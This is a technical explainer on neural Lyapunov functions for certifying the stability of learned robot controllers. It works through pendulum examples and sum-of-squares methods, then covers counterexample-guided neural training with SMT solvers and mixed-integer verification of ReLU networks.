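# Neural Lyapunov functions: learning a controller together with its proof of stability, and why this becomes hard as the number of states grows

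## What a Lyapunov function proves about a controlled system

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, much like energy, whose steady decrease proves that a controlled system settles at its target. A neural Lyapunov function is one represented by a neural network. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the underlying theory in 1892, and for most of the time since then engineers have had to find such functions by hand, one system at a time. Since 2019 researchers have trained networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, usually alongside a controller, and have used a separate program to prove that the result is sound. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of states, which are the numbers needed to describe the system at any moment. A pendulum has two states, while a quadrotor drone flying in three dimensions has twelve.

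### The pendulum and its controller

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a pendulum balancing upright above its pivot, these are the angle from the vertical, x₁, and the angular speed, x₂. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. With units that make mass, length and gravity all equal to one, and without friction, the rule is

x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = sin(x₁) + u

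where the prime means rate of change over time and u is the torque of a motor at the pivot. The term sin(x₁) is the pull of gravity, which grows as the pendulum leans.

An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays if it starts exactly there. The upright position is an equilibrium, but with the motor off, even the smallest lean grows into a fall. A feedback controller is a rule that computes u from the current state. For example, u = −2x₁ − 2x₂ pushes back against both the lean and the speed. The system and its controller together are called the closed loop, and the closed loop's motion depends only on its starting state.

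Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) describe several grades of stability in their survey of the field, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if, for any chosen distance, motions that start close enough to it stay within that distance. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and exponentially stable if their distance from it shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential. Few robots recover from every possible push, so in practice we need to know which states the system can start from and still return to the equilibrium. Those states make up the region of attraction (ROA).

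Simulating the system from many starting points gives an estimate of that region. *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems* does this for a pendulum with a weak motor, using 100,000 ten-second simulations from random angles and speeds for each set of parameters, and still treats the result as an approximation. More runs would still leave untested states between the starting points, and ten seconds may be too short to reveal a slow drift. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Trying ten values of each variable takes 100 runs for the pendulum and a trillion for the drone.

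For a simple controller, an engineer can often fill these gaps with algebra. Neural controllers, which have performed so well on robots, are harder to analyze. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, point out that these controllers, mostly trained by reinforcement learning, generally have no guarantee of stability, which could keep them out of safety-critical uses. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, add that the law often requires certification in aviation, driving and surgical robotics, and that regulators will hesitate to certify a controller they can neither explain nor verify.

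### The conditions

Nonlinear systems rarely have a simple formula for computing later motion from the starting state. Lyapunov's direct method, as described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, avoids the need for one by tracking a single well-chosen number that depends on the state.

A Lyapunov function V is modelled on energy. In *Underactuated Robotics*, his MIT course notes, Tedrake (2024) gives the example of a hanging pendulum with friction. Its motion has no closed-form solution, but its total energy changes at the rate −b·(speed)², where b is the friction coefficient, so the energy never rises. This alone does not prove that the pendulum comes to rest, because at the top of each swing the speed is zero and the energy momentarily stops falling. LaSalle's theorem completes the proof by showing that the system converges to the largest set of states in which it could remain forever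 without V falling. A pendulum at the top of a swing does not remain there, so it must eventually come to rest.

A Lyapunov function V generalizes energy to any system. In continuous time, with the target at x = 0, the conditions for asymptotic stability are

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state,
- V′(x) < 0 at every other state.

The last line is the decrease condition. V′ is the rate at which V changes along the closed-loop motion. By the chain rule, it is the slope of V in each coordinate direction times the speed of the state in that direction, summed over all the directions. The method is usable because one can compute V′ at a state without knowing where the motion goes next.

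A digital controller acts at fixed intervals, so much of the neural literature works in discrete time, where a function f takes each state to the next and the decrease condition becomes V(f(x)) < V(x). *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves that this condition is enough when V is continuous. If V levelled off at some value c above zero, the state would stay in a closed shell around the target, where the drop per step has a positive minimum. Once V was close enough to c, the next step would take it below c, which contradicts the assumption.

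Many papers use a slightly stronger condition. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ of its current value at each step. With κ = 0.1, V is below one percent of its starting value after 44 steps.

### Why a sublevel set is a trap

A sublevel set contains all states at which V is at or below some value. Suppose such a set is bounded and the decrease condition holds throughout it. A motion that starts inside would have to raise V to leave, but V only falls, so the motion stays inside and converges to the target. The whole set therefore lies in the region of attraction (ROA). The set is called a certified ROA because the proof covers every state in it, including those that nobody has simulated.

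Tedrake's simplest example is the system x′ = −x + x³, with V = ½x². The derivative V′ = −x² + x⁴ is negative for any nonzero x between −1 and 1. The certified region is that open interval, which in this case is also the true region of attraction, since the system stays at 1 or −1 if it starts there.

If V falls throughout a box around the target, the guarantee holds only for motions starting in a sublevel set of V that fits inside the box. A box is convenient for a computer to check, but V can be lower just outside one of its sides than in a corner inside it. A motion from that corner can therefore leave the box even though V falls the whole way, and it is not known whether V keeps falling outside the box.

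In discrete time, the state may jump over the boundary in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, handle this with a larger outer box that contains every state reachable in one step from the inner box. They set c slightly below the lowest value of V in the gap between the two boxes. If the state starts in the inner box with V below c, the next state is in the outer box and has a lower V, so it cannot be in the gap and must be in the inner box. Yang and colleagues instead verify, as part of the proof, that the next state stays in the box.

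A set that motions never leave is called forward-invariant. Song and colleagues note that if such a set contains no unsafe state, every motion that starts in it is safe for all time, whether or not it converges.

### A worked example

Near the upright position sin(x₁) is almost equal to x₁, so it makes sense to begin with the linear system x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = x₁ + u. Under the controller u = −2x₁ − 2x₂ the equation for the speed becomes x₂′ = −x₁ − 2x₂. The first function one would try is the squared distance from the target, V = x₁² + x₂². It gives

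V′ = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − 2x₂) = −4x₂²

This is never positive, but it is zero whenever x₂ = 0, however far the pendulum leans. This choice of V therefore fails the strict decrease condition, even though the system is linear and the controller is good. LaSalle's theorem would still complete the proof.

A tilted bowl does better. Take V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂², which is the same as x₁² + ½(x₁ + x₂)² and so is positive everywhere except at the target. Then

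V′ = (3x₁ + x₂)x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)(−x₁ − 2x₂) = −(x₁² + x₂²)

All the conditions now hold at every state. We can also compute the coefficients instead of guessing them. For a stable linear system x′ = Ax, we write V = xᵀPx, choose any positive definite matrix Q, and solve the Lyapunov equation PA + AᵀP = −Q for the matrix P. Setting Q to the identity gives the function above.

The real pendulum has sin(x₁) in place of x₁, and a real motor has a limit. Let it be 0.5 in either direction, half of the greatest torque that gravity can exert in these units. Consider the state (π/2, 0), with the pendulum horizontal and at rest. The controller computes a torque of −π, the motor delivers −0.5, and the speed changes at the rate 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Hence

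V′ = (π/2) × 0.5 ≈ +0.785

V rises, so this state is a counterexample. V is about 3.70 there, and any certified region has to stop short of that level.

At a lean of π/6, or 30 degrees, gravity cancels the motor's full torque and the pendulum stays there forever, so the certified region must exclude this state, where V is 0.41. The tightest limit comes from states where the pendulum leans only slightly but is moving outward. Near the state (0.11, 0.24), the rate V′ reaches zero while V is only about 0.073. Below that level V′ is negative everywhere except at the target, so the certified region is the set where V is less than 0.073. A pendulum at rest is inside this region if it leans less than about 13 degrees.

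The true region of attraction is larger than the certified one. Released at rest from 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, the pendulum returns to upright under this same controller, although V at that state is 0.24. The certificate is correct but conservative, and how conservative depends on the shape of V. Demirhan Coskun and colleagues found the same on their pendulums, where adding an energy-like term to a quadratic function enlarged the estimated regions. To find the level, they start high, draw random states, and lower the level to V(x) whenever V′ is not negative at x. They call the result certified, but this kind of search can only rule levels out. It could easily miss a small patch of states where V′ is not negative, such as the one near (0.11, 0.24).

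### What a better controller could and could not repair

Changing the controller cannot make this V decrease at the state (π/2, 0). V changes there at the rate (π/2)(1 + u), which is still positive at u = −0.5, the lowest torque the motor can supply.

This is the idea behind a control Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. At every state other than the target, at least one allowed input u makes the function fall. It therefore proves that a stabilizing action exists without specifying a controller. If the motor's torque is unlimited, the tilted bowl is a control Lyapunov function for the pendulum, because the torque affects V′ everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where V′ = −2x₁² is already negative. With the torque limited to 0.5, the bowl has this property only near the target. At the state that set the level of 0.073, the motor is already applying full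 torque in the direction that lowers V, so no controller could enlarge the certified region for this V, though a different V might. A good V is also no help if the controller pushes the wrong way, which is the basic reason to search for the two together.

Someone who already has a control Lyapunov function V can derive a controller from it. Dawson and colleagues describe a common method, which at each moment picks the smallest input that makes V fall fast enough. Another method, Sontag's universal formula, gives the input as an explicit expression. Pauli and Barreau (2026) note in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* that both methods require a suitable V, which is generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

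### The linear quadratic regulator

The standard source of a first V is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The engineer replaces the system with its linear approximation at the target, then penalizes the square of the deviation from the target and the square of the motor torque. The LQR is the controller that minimizes the total penalty over all future time. It is linear, so each torque is a fixed weighted sum of the state's numbers, and the weights come from solving the algebraic Riccati equation. For the upright pendulum, with all penalty weights equal to one, the controller is approximately u = −2.41x₁ − 2.41x₂, which is close to the one in the example.

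This controller comes with a Lyapunov function that takes no extra computation to find. Let V(x) be the total penalty the system will accumulate starting from x, which control engineers call the cost-to-go. V is zero at the target and, with these penalties, positive elsewhere. As the system moves, it accumulates part of the penalty, and V falls by exactly that amount. For a linear system, this V is quadratic and its sublevel sets are ellipses when there are two states and ellipsoids when there are more.

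The guarantee holds for the nonlinear system only near the target. Bof and colleagues show that the error of the linear approximation shrinks faster than the distance to the target, so near the target the negative term in the change of V outweighs the error. Farther away it may not, especially when a motor reaches its limit. An ellipse is also an arbitrary shape, since the true region of attraction need not resemble one. Neural networks allow more freedom in the shape of V and in the controller.

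### Neural networks, gradient descent and seeds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer i computes zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), though the last layer usually omits σ. The network takes in the state and outputs a torque if it is the controller, or a single number if it is the Lyapunov function. Dai and colleagues build two requirements into the controller. They subtract the network's output at the target, so that the torque there is exactly the one that holds the equilibrium, and they clip the result to the motor's limits.

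Training sets the parameters by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. Here the loss is the sum, over a batch of sampled states, of the amounts by which V fails to fall. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step the opposite way, draws new states and repeats, often many thousands of times. A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the sampled states, but it doesn't prove that they hold at the states between them.

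The initial parameters are random, and so are any states the program samples. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Repeating a run with the same seed, software and hardware should give the same result, but changing the seed gives a different network and sometimes makes training fail. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that training the controller and Lyapunov function together from random initial parameters often fails to converge, since a random controller may leave the system unstable, and an unstable closed loop has no Lyapunov function. They therefore first train the controller to imitate an LQR, then train V for that controller, and only then train both together. Pauli and Barreau also use linear theory, initializing their network for V as the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linearized system before training it.

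## From polynomial methods to the first jointly learned neural certificates (to 2019)

The quadratic function that comes with an LQR is the simplest polynomial that can serve as V. In the early 2000s, control theorists developed sum-of-squares programming, a way to search by computer among polynomials of higher degree. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) credits the idea to Parrilo and to Papachristodoulou and Prajna. The method returns a Lyapunov function together with an algebraic proof, which a trained network never provides on its own. However, it needs polynomial dynamics, the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of states, and it works poorly when the controller is unknown. Those limits are the main reason researchers turned to neural networks.

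### Sums of squares

If the dynamics and V are both polynomials, then so is V′, and proving the Lyapunov conditions means showing that certain polynomials are never negative. Checking this exactly is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree four, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Sum-of-squares programming uses a stricter test that a computer can carry out. It checks whether the polynomial equals q₁² + q₂² + … for some polynomials qᵢ, since such a sum cannot be negative. The tilted bowl from the worked example passes this test because it equals x₁² + ½(x₁ + x₂)².

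To find the squares, we list all monomials up to degree d (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and so on) in a vector z. A polynomial h of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when h = zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q, called a Gram matrix of h, with no negative eigenvalues. Many symmetric matrices give the same polynomial, because x₁² times x₂² is the same as x₁x₂ times itself. Searching among them for one with no negative eigenvalues is a semidefinite program. Semidefinite programs are convex, meaning any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, and solvers can handle them to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

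A semidefinite program can also search for V. When the controller is fixed, V′ depends linearly on the coefficients of V, so a single program can search for those coefficients and the Gram matrices for V and −V′ at the same time, as *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) describes.

For a region of attraction, V only has to decrease inside some set. If that set consists of the states where a polynomial g is at least zero, it is enough to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with −V′ = σ₀ + σ₁g. In Tedrake's example, x′ = −x + x³ and V = ½x², so −V′ = x² − x⁴ = x²(1 − x²). Choosing g = 1 − x², σ₀ = 0 and σ₁ = x² proves that V never increases while x is between −1 and 1.

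A failed search is inconclusive, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial, x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂²x₃² + x₃⁶. The restriction to polynomial dynamics also matters in robotics, where engineers have to replace sin(x₁) with a polynomial approximation and no polynomial reproduces the sharp corner in a motor's torque limit.

### Why an unknown controller makes the search bilinear

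Suppose the controller is also unknown. For the linearized pendulum, let V = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂² and u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂. The coefficient of x₂² in V′ is then b − 2ck₂, which contains the product of c, an unknown from V, and k₂, an unknown from the controller. Such an expression is called bilinear because it is linear in either group of unknowns when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

Products of unknowns make the problem nonconvex. For example, the requirement pk ≥ 1 holds at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but fails at their midpoint, (0, 0). Without convexity, the solver is no longer guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists. Dawson and colleagues add that the joint search often runs into numerical problems. A common workaround is to alternate between improving V with the controller fixed and improving the controller with V fixed. Each step is convex, but the method needs a stabilizing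 controller to start from, and the result depends on which one is chosen.

### How the matrix grows

With n states and monomials up to degree d, the vector z has C(n+d, d) entries, the number of ways to choose d items from n+d. The Gram matrix has that many rows and columns.

| States | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (pendulum) | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 (planar quadrotor) | 7 | 28 | 84 |
| 12 (3D quadrotor) | 13 | 91 | 455 |

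The decrease condition usually needs a larger matrix than V does. If V has degree four and the dynamics are cubic, V′ has degree six, so d is 3. For 12 states, the symmetric Gram matrix then has 103,740 distinct entries. Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019), in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, explain that most solvers compute and store large dense matrices at every step, so the time and memory they need tend to grow very quickly.

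For a fixed degree, the size grows roughly as nᵈ, much more slowly than a grid of test states, which grows exponentially. But the degree may also have to rise as states are added. Deciding stability is already NP-hard for systems whose terms are all cubic, and *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) concludes that we should not expect a bound on the degree that doesn't depend on the number of states.

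One remedy is to require the Gram matrix to be diagonally dominant. This turns the semidefinite program into a linear program, which takes much less computation to solve, but it excludes some valid functions. Another is to exploit sparsity when each state interacts with only a few others. Majumdar and colleagues report speedups of up to about 80 times for sparse linear systems.

### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

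In 2011 Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo showed that a polynomial Lyapunov function need not exist at all, even for a very simple stable system:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂
x₂′ = −x₂

Here x₂ decays exponentially whatever x₁ does, and once x₂ is below 1, x₁ shrinks too. Every motion therefore ends at the target. The function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves it, since

V′ = −(x₁² + 2x₂² + x₁²x₂² + (x₁ − x₁x₂)²) / (1 + x₁²)

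is negative everywhere except at the target.

While x₂ is above 1, however, x₁ grows. A motion that starts at (10, 10) passes through (e⁹, 1), where e⁹ is about 8,100. In general, a motion from (k, k) passes through (e^(k−1), 1). A polynomial V would have to be lower at the later state. But as k increases, V grows only like a power of k at (k, k) and exponentially at (e^(k−1), 1), so the condition fails for large k. (If V happens to be constant along the line x₂ = 1, the same argument works on a nearby line.) The V above avoids this problem because it uses a logarithm, and it falls from 104.6 to 19.0 on the motion from (10, 10). Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, extend the argument to show that no ratio of two polynomials works either.

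*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) gives results like this as one reason to prefer neural networks. They offer limited support for that choice, because a certificate for a robot covers only a bounded region. In this system, the trouble arises only far from the target, and a quadratic function works near it. More generally, *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem by Peet that exponentially stable polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions, and *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) bounds the degree needed.

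Systems that settle more slowly than exponentially may have no polynomial V, even close to the target. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, constructed such a system with two states and degree seven, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a cubic example. The 2018 proof also rules out every analytic function, meaning one that agrees with a power series around each point. A network built from the smooth function tanh is analytic, so it would also fail as V near that system's target.

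The stronger case for networks is practical. Dawson and colleagues note that both polynomials and networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but that a network's first layer grows only linearly with the number of states. Networks also don't require choosing monomials in advance or restricting the dynamics. But the search is no longer convex, so training can fail even when a solution exists, and the result comes without a proof.

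### Early networks

Researchers used counterexamples to repair candidate Lyapunov functions before they applied the idea to neural networks. Dawson and colleagues describe a method in which the engineer chooses the monomials and samples many states. At each sampled state, the Lyapunov conditions are linear in the unknown coefficients, so a linear program can find a candidate. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of mathematical constraints has a solution, then searches for a state that breaks the conditions. Any such state adds a constraint to the linear program. The loop ends with a proof or with a linear program that has no solution, which shows only that the chosen monomials were unsuitable.

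Neural attempts go back to 1994, when Prokhorov proposed using a network to construct Lyapunov functions. According to Dawson and colleagues, he used the network as a model of computation rather than as a flexible function to fit, and the approach did not scale. Serpen framed the task in 2005 as minimizing a loss, much as researchers do today, but neither he nor Prokhorov demonstrated a learned function. In 2006 Petridis and Petridis trained a certificate with a genetic algorithm to check the stability of a recurrent network. Noroozi and colleagues followed in 2008 with approximate Lyapunov functions for systems with two and three states. Little work followed until computing power and interest in neural networks had grown.

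### A neural certificate for a fixed controller

In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) took the controller as given and trained only V, for discrete-time systems. They started from the sum-of-squares form zᵀQz and replaced the fixed monomials in z with learned features φ(x), the outputs of a neural network. They then set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the sum of the squared outputs.

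This V is never negative, but it could be zero away from the target. To prevent that, they built every layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. The layers have no biases, the activation function is zero only at zero, and the top part of each weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI, which is always invertible. V is then positive everywhere except at the target for any values of the parameters, so training only has to address the decrease condition.

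They treated the rest as a classification problem, with the aim of making one sublevel set of V match the true region of attraction. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the largest sublevel set on which V provably falls, and call its level c.
2. Sample states from a somewhat larger sublevel set and simulate each of them for a fixed number of steps.
3. Label a state safe if its motion enters the proven set, because every motion in that set converges.
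4. Adjust V by gradient descent so that the safe states lie inside the target level and the others outside, with a heavy penalty wherever V fails to fall at a safe state.

The proof in the first step uses a grid. Suppose every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, and the change in V per time step varies by at most L per unit of distance. If V falls by more than Lτ at every grid point, it falls at every state. Chang and colleagues later described this as checking relaxed conditions by sampling. That description is unfair, because the condition at each grid point is stricter than the original and the conclusion covers all states. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The check also cannot succeed within a distance τ of the target, where the change in V is too close to zero.

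Richards and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with limited torque and an LQR controller. V was a neural network with three layers of 64 tanh units. After 18 rounds, the certified set covered most of the true region of attraction, and more of it than the sets obtained from the LQR's quadratic function or a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree six. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the sum-of-squares method could not represent the torque limit, so its polynomial was computed for a different system.

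### Training the controller and the certificate together

Dawson and colleagues identify *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which Chang and colleagues first presented in 2019, as the first proposal to optimize a controller and a neural Lyapunov function jointly. The method works in continuous time, and its Lyapunov function V is a network with two layers of tanh units. ReLU units are unsuitable because V′ depends on the slope of V, and a ReLU has no slope at its corner. The method allows any trainable controller, but Chang and colleagues report that theirs was almost always linear in practice, so the neural part of these first experiments was mostly the certificate.

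Both functions learn from one loss, the Lyapunov risk. For N sampled states x₁ to x_N it is

(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V′(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

The first term is positive wherever V is negative, and the second is positive wherever V rises. The last term pulls V towards zero at the target. The controller affects the risk only through V′, which depends on how the state moves. Gradient descent can therefore remove a violation by reshaping V, changing the controller, or both. It does not require a convex problem, so there is no need to alternate between the two, but it is not guaranteed to succeed.

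Every true Lyapunov function has a risk of zero, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, which does not prove stability. Even a nontrivial V with zero risk on the sampled states may violate the Lyapunov conditions elsewhere, so a separate falsifier has to search the whole domain.

The falsifier looks for a state x that satisfies

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V′(x) ≥ 0

where x₁ to xₙ are now the coordinates of one state. The first part leaves out a small ball around the target. Chang and colleagues give this constraint to dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as tanh and sine. dReal computes guaranteed ranges for each expression over a box of states, discards boxes that cannot contain a solution, and splits the remaining ones.

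Exact answers are impossible in general for such functions, so dReal allows a small tolerance δ. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the original constraint has no solution. If it returns "δ-satisfiable", a slightly loosened version of the constraint has a solution, so the state that comes back may not be a real counterexample. Such a false alarm adds an extra training state but cannot lead to a false proof. Repeated false alarms can, however, keep the loop from finishing.

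The complete procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the LQR for the linearized system and use it as the initial controller. Give V random parameters and draw 500 or 1,000 random states.
2. Lower the Lyapunov risk by gradient descent on the parameters of both functions.
3. Ask dReal for a state that satisfies the falsification constraint.
4. If dReal returns one, add it to the training states and go back to step 2.
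5. If dReal answers "unsatisfiable", stop. The conditions hold at every state in the domain outside the ball.

The certified region is then the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the domain. To enlarge it, Chang and colleagues add an optional loss term that controls how quickly V rises with distance from the target. They start training from the LQR controller because gradient descent makes only local improvements and rarely finds a good controller from random parameters.

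### One turn of the loop by hand

The pendulum with its weak motor shows what a single counterexample does. Let V = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂², where the coefficients start at the tilted bowl's values, a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.5. The controller is again u = −2x₁ − 2x₂, with the torque limited to 0.5. Suppose the falsifier returns the earlier counterexample, (π/2, 0).

At this state V is positive, and V(0) = 0, so only V′ contributes to the risk. For general coefficients, V′ = b × (π/2) × 0.5 ≈ 0.785b, so with b = 1 the state adds about 0.785 to the sum.

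The gradient is 0.785 with respect to b and zero with respect to a and c. It is also zero with respect to the controller gains, because the motor is at its limit and a small change in them does not alter the torque. Gradient descent can therefore only lower b. If we train on this state alone with an exaggerated step size of 0.5, b goes from 1 to 0.61, then 0.21, then −0.18. V now falls at (π/2, 0).

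When the falsifier runs again, it can now return (0.2, 0). At this state the motor delivers −0.4 and the speed changes at the rate −0.201, so V′ = b × 0.2 × (−0.201). V′ was −0.040 with the original b and is now +0.007. In a real run, training states near the target would have counteracted the change in b. But V falls at (π/2, 0) only if b is negative and at (0.2, 0) only if b is positive, so no quadratic V satisfies the decrease condition at both states with this controller.

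A neural V can, since its slope in the direction of x₂ may be positive at one state and negative at another. But if the domain is large enough, a neural V must fail too. Under this controller, a pendulum released from horizontal swings forever between 90 and about 199 degrees from upright. Because it keeps returning to the same state, V cannot decrease all along its path. The loop cannot detect this and would keep finding counterexamples until the user chose a smaller domain or a stronger motor. With unlimited torque, the original V and controller already give V′ = −3.36 at (π/2, 0).

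### The systems tested and the regions gained

Chang and colleagues reported full results for four systems. The path-following task is to steer a vehicle around a circle, and the ducted fan is a simplified aircraft hovering before landing. The times below are relative to those for the pendulum.

| System | States | Gradient steps | Learning time | Falsifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 430 | 1 | 1 |
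| Path following | 2 | 610 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 4,000 | 235 | 764 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 3,000 | 57 | 85 |

Computation time depends on the form of the dynamics as well as the number of states. The two-link robot, for example, took longer than the ducted fan although it has fewer states.

For the pendulum, the conditions held within a distance of 6 from the target. The LQR's region was an ellipse 6 units long and 0.1 wide, and the sum-of-squares region measured 1.75 by 1.2. The conditions held within a distance of 0.8 for path following and 0.5 for the two-link robot. Overall, Chang and colleagues report regions 300 to 600 percent larger than those from the LQR.

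The comparison with sums of squares is hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues write that the sum-of-squares function for the pendulum passed dReal's check, but they also show many trajectories leaving its region. Trajectories cannot leave a sublevel set on which V decreases, so the function or the region must have been wrong for the system they simulated. The proofs for the ducted fan and the linked robot are also qualified, because after training converged, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

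### The ball around the target

Excluding a ball around the target prevents the solver from reporting false counterexamples there, which it would otherwise do however good V was. V′ is exactly zero at the target and only slightly negative nearby. For the tilted bowl near the upright position, V′ is about −(x₁² + x₂²), so a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 cannot distinguish it from zero at any state within 0.1 of the target.

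It also means that the proof no longer establishes convergence to the target itself. If V falls only outside the ball, the proof shows that every motion starting in the certified region eventually enters the ball. V may rise inside the ball, so the motion may leave again, and the proof then guarantees only that the motion stays within the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the whole ball.

That set can be much larger than the ball. Chang and colleagues' definition compares ε with the squared distance, and they give ε = 0.04 for the pendulum, so the radius is 0.2. (Their algorithm listing calls ε itself the radius.) For the tilted bowl, the highest value of V on a ball of radius 0.2 is 0.068, and the sublevel set at that level extends 0.48 from the target. The whole certified region in the weak-motor example had a level of only 0.073, so with this exclusion the proof would establish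 almost nothing except that the pendulum stays in the region.

Chang and colleagues defend excluding the ball by arguing that it covers only physically insignificant disturbances and does not affect the sublevel sets outside it. The second argument is correct, and the first is reasonable when the region is large and the ball is tiny. If the linearized closed loop is stable, its quadratic Lyapunov function can also serve as a second certificate that covers the gap near the target. The two proofs together are complete if the region where the quadratic function is valid contains the sublevel set where, by the first proof, the state ends up.

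Later work has mostly stated the weaker result openly and made the excluded set smaller or better behaved. Yang and colleagues exclude a small rectangle. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, exclude a sublevel set of V instead. They choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and verify that V falls throughout the band between them and that the motion points inward wherever the larger sublevel set touches the edge of the domain. Every motion starting in the larger set therefore enters the smaller one in finite time and never leaves it.

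This still does not prove convergence to the target, but it rules out the excursions that a ball or rectangle permits. Verifying even a very thin band proves that the state cannot leave the inner set. The level c₁ can start slightly above the value of V at the target, and the verifier raises it only when it finds a counterexample near the inner edge. The excluded set is therefore at most slightly larger than the remaining violations require.

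### Controllers that do not hold the target

Li and colleagues also found a more basic error. A system can converge to a target only if the controller's input there keeps the state constant. In the code that Chang and colleagues released, the linear controller has no constant term, so its output at the target is always zero. This is correct for the pendulum, which needs no torque when perfectly upright, but wrong for path following, because a vehicle on a circle has to keep its wheels turned. With zero steering it drives straight off the path, so the target is not an equilibrium and the claim of asymptotic stability is false.

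The falsifier could not have detected this, because the target lies inside the excluded ball. The decrease condition can hold everywhere outside the ball even though the vehicle does not stay at the target.

Li and colleagues found the same problem when they tested controllers that Wang and Fazlyab had released with a 2024 method. None of them kept the system at the target. One was for the double integrator, a mass that the input pushes directly. The input at the target should be zero, but the controller gave 0.3733, which would set the mass moving. Li and colleagues avoid this simply by building the correct input at the target into their own controllers, as Dai and colleagues do.

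### FOSSIL

Researchers also turned the loop into general software. According to Dawson and colleagues, one group combined neural candidates with SMT solvers in several papers, both for Lyapunov functions and for barrier functions, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe set. The group then merged these methods into a single tool, FOSSIL, released in 2021. The user supplies the dynamics, the domain and the network size. FOSSIL trains a candidate, translates it into a formula, and passes it to dReal or to Z3, an SMT solver that handles polynomial constraints exactly. The first version took the controller as given, and a later one can train it too.

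FOSSIL's main addition to the loop is to generate more states around each counterexample and add them all to the training data. It does this because an SMT solver normally returns one counterexample per call, and a single state has little influence on a loss averaged over hundreds of others.

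## Exact search for the worst violation with mixed-integer programs (2020 to 2023)

An SMT solver such as dReal reports the first state it cannot rule out. The conditions may fail there by only a tiny amount or, because of the solver's tolerance, not at all. Around 2020 researchers began to replace it with a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such a solver finds the state in the box where the violation is largest. If the largest violation is zero, the conditions hold everywhere in the box. This requires the controller, the dynamics and V to be piecewise linear, meaning their graphs consist of flat pieces. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, but the dynamics of a pendulum or a drone are not. The two main methods of these years differ mostly in how they handle such dynamics.

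### Turning a neuron into linear constraints

A ReLU neuron computes y = max(h, 0) from its input h. Suppose we know that h lies between −2 and 3. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace such a neuron with four linear constraints:

y ≥ h
y ≥ 0
y ≤ 3a
y ≤ h + 2(1 − a)

Here a is a binary variable (0 or 1). If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ h, which together with the first gives y = h. Since y cannot be negative, neither can h. If a = 0, the third constraint forces y to be 0, and the first then requires h to be at most 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. For general bounds l ≤ h ≤ u, the 3 becomes u and the 2 becomes −l.

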